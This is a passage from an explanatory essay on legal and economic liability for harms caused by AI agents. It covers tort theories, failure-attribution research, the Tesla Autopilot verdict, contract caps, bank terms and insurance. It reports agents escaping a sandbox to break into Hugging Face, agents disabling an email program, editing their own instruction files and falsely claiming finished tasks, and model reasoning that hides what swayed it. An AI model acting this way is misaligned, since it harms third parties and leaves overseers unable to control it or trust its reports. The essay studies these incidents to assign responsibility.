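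Another weakness of relying on lawsuits is that a victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it, but smaller organisations might not, or might never learn whose agents were responsible. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of mandatory reporting of rogue models. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". These instructions are closer to a new rule than to relying on lawsuits.

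Industry executives also signed a document at the White House on 29 September, agreeing that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding". Hugging Face can't sue on a moral commitment, but the commitment might still be useful as evidence in court. If a company publicly promises certain controls and then omits them, others can more easily argue that the omission was careless or the promise deceptive.

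### Objective standards, stricter liability, or a new legal person

Legal scholars have proposed more general ways to deal with acts that nobody intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI has no intentions, courts should stop looking for them and instead judge the companies that design and use AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care. They think nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

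In the Hugging Face case, this would remove the advantage OpenAI gets from having software do what a human tester might have done. The main difficulty is deciding what reasonable care means. Courts know roughly what to expect of a careful driver, but engineers still disagree about how to contain an agent that can escape a sandbox on its own. A victim also gets nothing if the company met the standard and the agent escaped anyway. Objective standards are much easier to defend for compensation than for punishment, so they do not solve the problem in criminal law.

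Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing for strict liability because he considers developing and using the most advanced AI an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. He would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the company had risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. The Hugging Face break-in is arguably such an accident, since the damage was limited but agents with the same abilities might have got into a hospital.

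Under current American law, the traditional strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities would fit the Hugging Face case badly. It mainly covers physical harm, and it requires that the activity remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. OpenAI could argue that a better sandbox would have worked, but that would make it harder to deny negligence. Many people will also object that strict liability could discourage useful research. In the economics of accidents, the strength of that objection depends on whether developers can reduce the danger and how much of the benefit they keep.

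Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard base their model on medieval English animal law. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they sort AI systems by risk and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. A city's chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the occasional mistake. Software that sets priorities in an emergency room is like a pit bull, which the law should regulate closely through its owner. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed is like a fox, mostly harmless but nobody's responsibility, while a dangerous system beyond anyone's control is like a wolf.

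Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong in an important respect, because everyone knows whose agents they were. They were more like dangerous dogs that escaped from their owner's yard. Under common law, someone who keeps an animal they know to be dangerous is usually liable for the harm it does, however carefully they confined it. OpenAI knew what its models could do. The wolf category will become more useful if agents start to earn money and run copies of themselves without a company operating them, because those agents would have no owner.

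That possibility is also the best argument for legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for personhood in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that AI systems with the right to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and therefore a reason to cooperate with people.

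The standard objection is that companies would use such persons to shield themselves from liability. Here, a developer could put each agent in charge of its own legal entity with only a few dollars in the bank. If Hugging Face sued the agent and won, the agent could not pay the damages.

The July attack also shows a practical problem with treating AI agents as legal persons. About 700 agents took part, as parallel copies of a few models, and a court would have to decide whether they counted as 700 persons, one person per model, or a single group. OpenAI could have ended all of them by stopping the test. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, so in those states, at least, anyone whose systems an agent breaks into will have to sue a company or a human being.

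## Can investigators find the link that failed and measure its share?

Whichever company the tenants sue, someone will have to work out what went wrong on the night of the frost. If evidence is missing, a court may presume part of the answer. But a company that wants to rebut the presumption, or recover some of the money from another company, still has to find the step that failed and show how much that step contributed to the harm.

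### What a usable record holds

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of a record affect whether the failing step can be found. The researchers collected full records of 220 failed runs by AI agents, including each component's inputs, outputs, tool calls and instructions, and the design of the system. An automated method identified the failing step in 30% of cases when it read the full records, but in only 19% when the researchers removed the inputs. In the heating case, a log of outputs alone would show that the agent recommended closing the valve, but not whether anyone had given it the temperature.

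These records were meant for engineers debugging their own systems. They show the order of the steps but not the time of day, and they don't name the person who authorised the agent. The tenants' lawyers would need more:

| What to record | What it would settle in the heating case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the agent received the outdoor temperature |
| Model version | Whether the vendor had replaced the model since the last frost |
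| Instructions | The exact wording in force that night |
| Tool calls | The command to the valve controller, and the controller's reply |
| Permissions | Which valves the agent could close, and which checks were on |
| Handoffs | What each system passed to the next, and what it left out |
| Time | Whether the alert reached the engineer before the pipes froze |
| Delegated authority | The person and the company that gave the agent control of the valves |

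Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate entry for every handoff between agents. The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only part of this table, since they apply to the logs that a high-risk AI system itself generates.

Engineers can use a shared trace identifier to join logs from different companies. The first system gives the task a number and every later system copies it into its own log, like the tracking number on a parcel. The number shows which records belong together, but not whether they are complete or true, or whether one step caused the next. It works only where systems send each other messages. The purchasing agent ordered heat in response to a shortage, not a message from the first agent about the valve. The two events were connected through the pipes, so investigators would have to reconstruct the link from times and sensor readings.

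A digital identity for each agent would show which one sent a command. This is usually a secret cryptographic key that the agent uses to sign its messages. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a key proves only that someone possesses it, not who is operating the agent or whether its code is original. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, came with a valid token. Their prototype adds a biometric check of the owner, a public register of agents, and a mathematical proof that the running program is the one in the register. If all this worked, the tenants would know which program had recommended the closure, but they would still have to show that it was defective. Companies would also have to recognise each other's agents, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps.

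A signed authorisation links the agent to a person. A director of the heating company might sign a statement that the agent may close valves in one district until the end of March. The signature proves that someone with the director's key approved that power, but not that the director understood the risk. If the statement only allows the agent to "manage the network", people can still argue about whether that covers shutting off a substation in a frost.

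### When the authority itself is in dispute

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, a chat server and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Some agents obeyed people other than their owners, and some were vulnerable to people posing as the owner.

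One agent disabled its whole email program during a conflict about keeping information confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, and it did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone. Responsibility could lie with whoever made the request, the owner who gave the agent such broad powers, or whoever set up its email without a way to delete messages. A technical log would show only that the agent ran a permitted command on its own machine.

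Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing the identity an account displays with verified authority. An investigator therefore can't tell from a display name in a log whether the owner gave an order. The agents in their study could also edit the files that held their own instructions. An investigator who opened such a file a week later might find different instructions from those in force when the agent acted, so a usable record has to include a copy of the file from each step.

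### How well software finds the failing step

A long agent task can produce far more text than an investigator wants to read, so researchers have tested whether software can identify the agent and the step at fault. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and elsewhere published the best-known test, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failures that experts labelled by hand. The best methods at the time identified the agent at fault in about half of cases and the exact step in about one in seven.

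Newer models do much better on the same test. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of short logs and 82% of long ones. Finding the exact step was still harder than naming the agent. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small program on failures whose causes were already known.

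| Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best method at the time | About 14% |
| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps) | Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 51% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 29 steps) | Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues' 220 failures | Reading the full record and re-running parts of the task | 33% |
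| Planted errors | Duan and colleagues' program | 91% |
| Natural failures | Duan and colleagues' program | 27% |

The 91% is the least relevant number for a court. It comes from *Who&When Pro*, a collection in which researchers replayed part of a successful run and then planted an error. They therefore know the right answer when they score the program, but real failures are messier. The comparison also exaggerates the difference between planted and natural failures, because the program had about six records to choose from in each planted failure and about 27 in each natural one, and it had far fewer natural failures to learn from.

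The score on the long logs is uncertain too. The scores for those logs are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, so Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only 28 of them, which would make each log worth about 3.6 percentage points. A method that often misses the exact step can still save an investigator time. On long logs, *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the steps that depend on each other, found the exact step 29% of the time but came within five steps 53% of the time.

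Software can do better on a broader question. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined whether failures on coding tasks were the agent's fault or the task's. An AI judge that could run the code itself agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. That bias could favour the heating vendor, so a court should ask who chose the tool and how often it errs in the vendor's favour.

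### Which step counts as the failure

These scores assume that each failure has one right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from one who thought it fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that older tests marked many reasonable answers as wrong, which makes the software look worse than it is. Two honest expert witnesses could also read the heating company's logs and blame different steps.

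Some of the disagreement comes from which rule the experts follow. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a set of long logs in which the cause is the earliest error that nobody corrected. If the instruction already contained the error, the instruction is to blame; otherwise the recipient is. Under this rule, the cause in the heating case is the agent's recommendation, unless someone had told the agent to cut supply regardless of the weather. Chen and colleagues blame a later component if it was supposed to catch the error and didn't, so a plausibility check that examined the command and let it through would be at fault. Burgess's Downstream Principle puts the responsibility on whoever accepted the recommendation and acted on it. The same log can therefore support three answers, and choosing between them is partly a decision about who should have done what.

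All these methods also miss faults that left no entry in that night's log, such as a check that someone switched off months earlier or a frost cut-out that nobody installed. In the heating case, these may be the most important faults. Investigators would find them by comparing the system's settings and design with what a sensible engineer would have built.

### Running the failure again

Investigators can't tell from a log alone whether something caused a failure or merely happened at the same time. Suppose the heating agent received an unusually long list of sensor readings just before it recommended the closure. The list may have confused the model, or it may have been irrelevant. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames the list should have to restore the system to that moment, shorten the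 list, and see whether the agent behaves differently.

*CARE* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customer-service agents. Engineers replay the failure and change the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If they can't isolate the cause, they record "multi-cause" or "unknown". Courts and journalists may dislike those labels, but making engineers name a single cause would be worse, because the company might retrain its model when the problem was a broken tool.

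Replaying a failure accurately is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied a test system at 24 different moments and let each copy continue. The system's tools failed at random, as real ones do. The copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tools had a 5% failure rate, and in 20 cases when the rate was 20%. But copies from the same moment always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The copies did not include the system's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that as well, the copies matched the original run in all 24 cases. The differences never changed the final result in this test, and the test involved no AI model, so it is unclear how much they matter for real agents.

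Exact replay may be impossible if the model runs on its developer's servers, or if the developer has retired it. The heating investigators could still run the agent a hundred times on that night's data. If it recommended closing the valve in 60 runs with the temperature missing and in 2 runs with it included, they would have good evidence that the missing temperature mattered, but they couldn't be certain that it determined the outcome that night. Since they couldn't repeat the freeze in the building, they would have to simulate the pipes, as Volvo simulated Herzberg's movements after the Tempe crash.

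### A model's own account of why it acted

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators will look there first. This text is a useful lead but unreliable evidence of why a model produced a particular output. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

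Zheng and colleagues found a related mismatch in much smaller models. In their basic test, one open model, Qwen 7B, identified the failing step in only 13% of short logs. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text, and the classifier found the step in 48% of the logs. A model's written answer can therefore leave out information that its activations contain.

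A more basic problem is that the reports agents write after the event can be false. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The valve controller's record is therefore better evidence that a valve closed than the agent's statement.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it suggests what to test. If the heating agent's text mentioned low demand that night, investigators could replay the decision with higher demand. If the agent still closed the valve, low demand was probably not the reason.

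### How a jury divided the fault for a Tesla crash

Courts have to assign shares even when the evidence is incomplete. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software on. According to Carrier Management (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

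Angulo and her family sued Tesla in Benavides v. Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, although he admitted he had not been driving safely. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School, Tesla was ordered to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct.

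The two sides also fought over the car's data. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla told the victims' side it did not have crucial electronic records of the crash. The victims' lawyers had a copy of the data from the car's Autopilot unit, and a hacker they hired found the records. An extract on FlowingData (2025) adds that the data were marked for deletion, and that the copy showed Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision within moments. According to another extract, on Pixel Envy, Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

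A company can fail to find data without hiding them, but either way the victims didn't have the data until someone opened the car's copy. They were lucky that the car kept one. The heating tenants would have no such copy and would depend on the companies' own records.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive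 damages have no legal basis, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

The jury's percentages don't settle that point, because punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company with a third of the responsibility may have behaved worse than a driver with two thirds. But the percentages could still affect the amount. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or else limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the site CarComplaints, gives the total as $242,570,000, which leaves $42.57 million for compensation after the punitive damages. Three times that compensation is about $128 million. But the compensation covers only Tesla's third of the victims'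 losses, which came to $129 million. A limit of three times the whole loss would be $387 million and wouldn't reduce the punitive damages.

### Calculating each fault's share

Jurors get no formula for choosing 33% over 40%. Computer scientists and economists have formulas, which work well for simple cases. Suppose the harm in the heating case needed three faults:

- The agent wrongly recommended closing the valve.
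- Someone had switched off a check that would have rejected implausible commands.
- The network had no frost cut-out, a device that keeps valves open in freezing weather.

Each of these is a "but-for" cause, meaning that the pipes would not have burst without it.

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a fault's responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that fault. In the heating case, the outcome already depends on each fault, so k is 0 and each fault scores 1. The scores add up to 3 because each measures how close a fault came to making the difference by itself, not its share of a total.

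The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can also divide a harm among the faults that caused it. The method adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns the whole harm to the fault that completes it. Each fault's share is its average across all the orders. The pipes burst only once all three faults are present, and each fault comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third.

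Suppose instead that two agents had each ordered the closure and either order was enough. Neither order is a but-for cause, since the valve would have closed anyway. Neither agent would therefore be responsible under a simple but-for test, which seems absurd. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this. If we remove one order, the outcome depends on the other, so k is 1 and each order scores one half. The Shapley value also gives one half, because whichever order comes first completes the harm.

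The two measures can give very different results in a mixed case. Suppose the harm required both the lack of a frost cut-out and at least one of the two orders.

| Case | Cause | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults, all necessary | Each fault | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two orders, either sufficient | Each order | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two orders, either sufficient, plus no cut-out | No cut-out | 1 | 2/3 |
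| Two orders, either sufficient, plus no cut-out | Each order | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The last two cases could describe the same accident. The only difference is whether the investigators count the missing cut-out as a cause or treat it as background. When they count it, each order's Shapley share falls from one half to one sixth, while its score on the other measure stays the same. A company that wants a smaller Shapley share can therefore look for more causes to add.

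Shapley shares also depend on whether we count faults or companies. If the heating company caused both the disabled check and the missing cut-out, it has two of the three faults and a share of two thirds. If we count companies, there are only two parties, the vendor and the heating company, and each gets half. We can't determine mathematically which way of counting is right.

Investigators may also lack the facts they need to calculate these measures. To calculate Shapley shares for three faults, they need to know what would have happened under all eight combinations of present and absent faults. With ten faults, there are 1,024 combinations. Since an agent's output varies from run to run, investigators would have to test many combinations repeatedly.

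### From causes to fault, and from fault to money

Fault depends on what each party had a duty to do, what it knew or should have known, and how far it fell short of reasonable care, so even a perfect measure of causal share would not measure fault. The frost, for example, was also a but-for cause of the burst pipes. If we add it to the three faults, its Shapley value is a quarter of the harm, although weather cannot be at fault. A careful employee who installed the valve would also be a cause of the harm without being at fault.

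In Benavides v. Tesla, if McGee's inattention and Tesla's design were both necessary for the crash, each scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and has a Shapley share of one half. The jury instead assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, presumably because it thought McGee's conduct was worse.

Chockler and Halpern distinguished responsibility from blame. They define blame as the degree of responsibility a party could expect before acting, averaged over the situations it thought possible. Suppose the vendor believed there was a one in ten chance that a customer's network was set up so that a wrong recommendation would burst the pipes. Its blame for a wrong recommendation would then be one tenth, even if its responsibility turned out to be 1. This is closer to how people think about fault, but taken literally, it means a vendor could lower its blame by never asking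 customers about frost protection and assuming that all is well. A court would ask what the vendor should have believed, which no formula can determine.

The tenants may not need any of these numbers. Under joint and several liability, which the EU's product liability rules apply to manufacturers, they can claim the full amount from any company that is liable. Suppose a court sets the injured tenant's loss at 60,000 euros and divides the fault between the heating company (50%), the vendor (40%) and the developer (10%). If the vendor then goes bankrupt and the other two pay only their own shares, the tenant receives 36,000 euros. With joint and several liability, the tenant can collect all 60,000 from the heating company.

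Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of the damages, so the jury's percentages determined how much compensation Tesla owed. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla, less anything McGee had paid them.

A company with little fault may have to pay for almost everything, which can seem unfair. In the heating example, the tenant could also collect the full 60,000 euros from the developer, which was only 10% at fault. The developer could recover the heating company's share, but probably not much from the bankrupt vendor. Someone has to bear that loss, and it would be less fair to leave it with the tenant, who did nothing wrong.

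The tenant must still prove that at least one company is liable. The companies are better placed to argue about the shares, since they have the logs and can afford the experts. They can also agree on the shares in their contract before anything goes wrong, so they won't need the formulas either.

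## Who should bear the loss if the aim is fewer accidents?

Making someone pay the tenants can't undo the damage from the burst pipes, so economists who study accident law are more interested in how liability affects future accidents. A company that expects to pay for burst pipes has a reason to prevent them. A vendor that would pay nothing saves money by leaving out a temperature check, even if the tenants lose far more than it saves. Liability should make the vendor treat the tenants' losses as its own. The aim is to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. Some accidents will therefore still happen, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause.

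### Is a precaution worth its price?

The best-known version of this test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if its burden, B, was less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, economists compare B with how much the precaution reduces the expected harm, P × L.

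Suppose the heating agent has a 1% chance each year of wrongly shutting a substation in a frost, which would cause 2 million euros of harm. The expected harm is 20,000 euros a year. The vendor could add a plausibility check, or the heating company could have a person approve every closure, day and night.

| Precaution | Yearly cost (euros) | Remaining chance | Expected harm averted | Cost plus remaining harm |
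|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 0 | 20,000 |
| Plausibility check | 3,000 | 0.2% | 16,000 | 7,000 |
| Round-the-clock approval | 30,000 | 0.1% | 18,000 | 32,000 |

The check is worth buying. Approval prevents slightly more accidents, but it costs 30,000 euros to avert 18,000 euros of harm, which is worse than doing nothing. Once the check is in place, approval is even less worthwhile, because only 4,000 euros of expected harm is left to avert. Under Hand's formula, a company would be negligent for skipping the check but not for skipping approval.

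The 1% chance is uncertain because a new agent has no accident record. But the check would be worthwhile even if the true chance were only 0.2%, since it would avert 3,200 euros of harm a year and cost 3,000.

Approval has a lower total cost than the check once the harm from a wrong closure exceeds 27 million euros. If the substation also served a hospital and a wrong closure would cost 40 million, the total would be 83,000 euros a year with the check alone and 70,000 with approval alone. In that case the company should probably have both, because the total would fall to 41,000 if the engineer caught nine in ten of the mistakes that got past the check.

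Approval can also be worthwhile if it costs less. Suppose the harm is again 2 million euros, but the company asks for approval only in freezing weather, at a cost of 2,500 euros a year. An engineer who caught nine in ten of the mistakes that the plausibility check missed would avert 3,600 euros of harm a year. But those mistakes look plausible, so the engineer may well miss them too. An engineer who caught only half of them would avert 2,000 euros of harm a year, which is less than the approval costs.

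The formula also requires someone to value the tenant's injury in money, and it adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The tenants bear the remaining 4,000 euros of expected harm unless the law shifts the loss to someone else.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. For the burst pipes, this is probably the vendor, which can program the check once and include it in every copy it sells. The heating company could wire a thermometer to its own controller, perhaps for not much more. The developer, which knows nothing about these heating networks, would have to train a general-purpose model to be careful with them. The tenants could have drained their pipes only if someone had warned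 them.

Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea. Their test puts the loss on whoever is in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. A court using it doesn't need to do Hand's arithmetic itself, which helps when the technology changes every few months. But here the vendor knows how often its agent is wrong, and the heating company knows which pipes would freeze, so neither can do the sum in the table unless the other shares what it knows.

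### Negligence, strict liability and how much to use the agent

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, compared the two main liability rules, negligence and strict liability, in 1980. By his argument, if the vendor and the heating company were one firm and courts got the facts right, either rule would lead the firm to buy the 3,000-euro check. Under negligence, it would buy the check to avoid 20,000 euros a year in expected damages. Under strict liability, it would still face 4,000 euros in expected damages after buying the check, but the total of 7,000 is less than 20,000.

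Negligence and strict liability differ in how much the firm will use the agent. Suppose the agent saves 5,000 euros of heat a year. Under negligence, the firm pays 3,000 euros for the check and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it gains 2,000 euros and uses the agent. But those accidents cost the tenants 4,000 euros a year, which makes the overall result a loss of 2,000 euros. Under strict liability, the firm bears that loss, so it will leave the agent off, or perhaps run it only in summer, when nothing freezes.

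In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. Shavell's model offers one answer. Under negligence, people take the right amount of care, but they make too much use of anything that stays dangerous even when everyone is careful. Negligence also works less well for precautions a court can't see. A judge can ask whether there was a temperature check, but will struggle to say whether a developer should have spent another month on training. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do that work anyway.

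Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile uses. If the agent reduced pollution, and this was worth 3,000 euros a year to the neighbourhood, using it would bring a net benefit of 1,000 euros. The firm would still leave it off, because it pays for all the harm and keeps only part of the benefit. Shavell also showed that neither rule leads both sides to behave as they should when victims can reduce the risk by doing less of an activity. This matters for road accidents but much less for tenants, who can't sensibly go without a home in winter.

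### Several firms, and firms that cannot pay

The vendor and the heating company are in fact separate, and splitting strict liability between them weakens each one's reason to take care. If the vendor bears half of any loss, the check saves it 8,000 euros a year in expected damages, more than the 3,000 it costs. If the vendor bears only 10%, the check saves it 1,600, so it has no financial reason to add the check. A negligence rule avoids this problem, at least in theory. If only one firm was careless, it pays for the whole loss, so each firm has a reason to be careful when the others are. In practice this depends on the chance of proving who was at fault.

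Another problem is that a firm may have too little money to pay for the harm it causes, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A vendor with assets of 200,000 euros and no insurance can't lose more than that, even if it is liable for all 2 million. Under strict liability, the check lowers its expected payments from 2,000 euros a year to 400, a saving of 1,600, but the check costs 3,000. The vendor would need assets above 375,000 euros before the check paid for itself. Under negligence it would need 300,000, because adding the check removes its liability altogether.

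Software makes this worse because the same mistake can happen in many places at once. If one update misjudged frost at 50 networks on the same night, the harm could reach 100 million euros, and few vendors have that much. Lawmakers can require insurance, make a richer company such as the developer liable too, or require the check in advance.

### How contracts move the loss

Whom the law initially holds liable would matter less if everyone affected could bargain easily, as Ronald Coase argued in 1960. The heating company, for example, would pay the vendor 3,000 euros for a check that saved it 16,000. But the tenants have no part in that negotiation, and a small buyer often gets standard terms it cannot change.

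Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes what those terms usually contain. Suppliers provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. They exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and they cap whatever liability remains at the fees the customer has paid. Indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, are narrow. A supplier might cover a claim that its software infringes a copyright, but not a claim by a job applicant or one of the customer's vendors whom the agent has wronged. The customer is usually responsible for legal compliance, and may have no right to see the logs or to suspend the agent in real time.

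If such a cap applies to the heating vendor and the vendor charges 24,000 euros a year, its expected liability to the heating company is at most 240 euros a year. The check would reduce that by 192 euros. Apart from the tenants' own claims under the EU's product liability rules, the contract has removed almost all of the vendor's reason to spend 3,000 euros on the check.

A cap can be reasonable. The buyer may get a lower price in return, and it controls the agent's permissions, so it should bear some of the risk of setting them too widely. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that suppliers want their ordinary limits to apply to AI. Its lawyer Luke Scanlon says the case for higher limits is that a failure in the underlying system could be systemic rather than isolated. That risk is a good reason for the buyer to want more protection, but it may also leave a small vendor unable to promise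 it.

Bargaining power doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. The trade publication Reworked lists three protections buyers could seek: an accuracy warranty for the particular use, partial cover for losses from serious errors, and a duty to disclose known problems. It reports that large financial institutions could demand all three but that most don't.

### When a customer's agent moves money

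Banks have been quicker to protect themselves from their own customers' agents. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* come close to the warning about customers' losses that ActuIA reported. They make whoever uses an agent "responsible for any actions or errors" that follow when it misreads its instructions or exceeds its authority. But the terms also preserve the bank's legal obligations to its clients, so they can't put every loss on the customer. The bank's executives were also more careful than the headlines, telling investors on 13 October that customers *could* face liability, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

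The main legal obligation here comes from the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, to as little as 50 dollars if they report the problem promptly. A bank can't make them sign this protection away. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the password to the person who made it and never told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, warns that the limit may therefore not apply to transfers made by agents. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) worries about the opposite, that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. Because an agent is not a person, either reading is possible until a court or regulator decides.

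Other banks have gone in the same direction. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms on outside AI tools, effective 24 November. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the terms treat the customer as having approved whatever the agent does, even when it exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise. The bank also accepts no duty to check that the agent's instructions are valid.

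These terms have some merit on Calabresi's test, because a customer can avoid the danger without spending anything by keeping the password private. But once the agent is running, the bank is better placed to notice an odd transfer and hold it, and it has little reason to look if it never pays for the loss. The computer scientist Ross Anderson found a precedent in disputes over cash machines. American banks had to refund customers unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure. Anderson reported that British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks. This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is suggestive at best because the two countries differed in other ways.

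For now, many banks are limiting AI agents' access to accounts. JPMorgan blocks agents that log in with customers' passwords (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). Bank of America will keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The broker Charles Schwab plans a less drastic limit, which would let outside models read a client's balances through a controlled connection but not transfer money (凤凰网, 2026, *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限*). Somewhat like the plausibility check, this would prevent the most expensive accidents and keep much of the benefit.

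Bill Demchak, who runs the bank PNC, wants AI developers to bear responsibility as well, The Korea Daily reports. A banker has an obvious interest in saying so, but he has a point about cases where an agent misunderstands a clear instruction, because neither the bank nor the customer can repair the model.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance spreads losses that would ruin a single firm, and it can make firms safer if the price depends on their precautions. An insurer that understood the heating agent would charge the company about 16,000 euros a year less if the check were in place. If the insurer couldn't tell safe agents from dangerous ones, it would have to charge the same for both, and a policyholder would gain nothing by being careful. Economists call the resulting loss of care moral hazard.

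Many insurers would rather exclude harm from AI than guess at the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies, covering any use of AI. An American heating company with Verisk's exclusion in its general liability policy might discover after the frost that it had no cover for the burst pipes, because its agent runs on a language model. Insurers worry most about one faulty model causing thousands of claims at once, since insurance depends on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

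Others sell dedicated cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy that pays for certain losses when a system performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. This policy would help if the heating agent had deteriorated after an update, but perhaps not if it had always handled frosts badly and nobody had tested for them. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard before insuring them.

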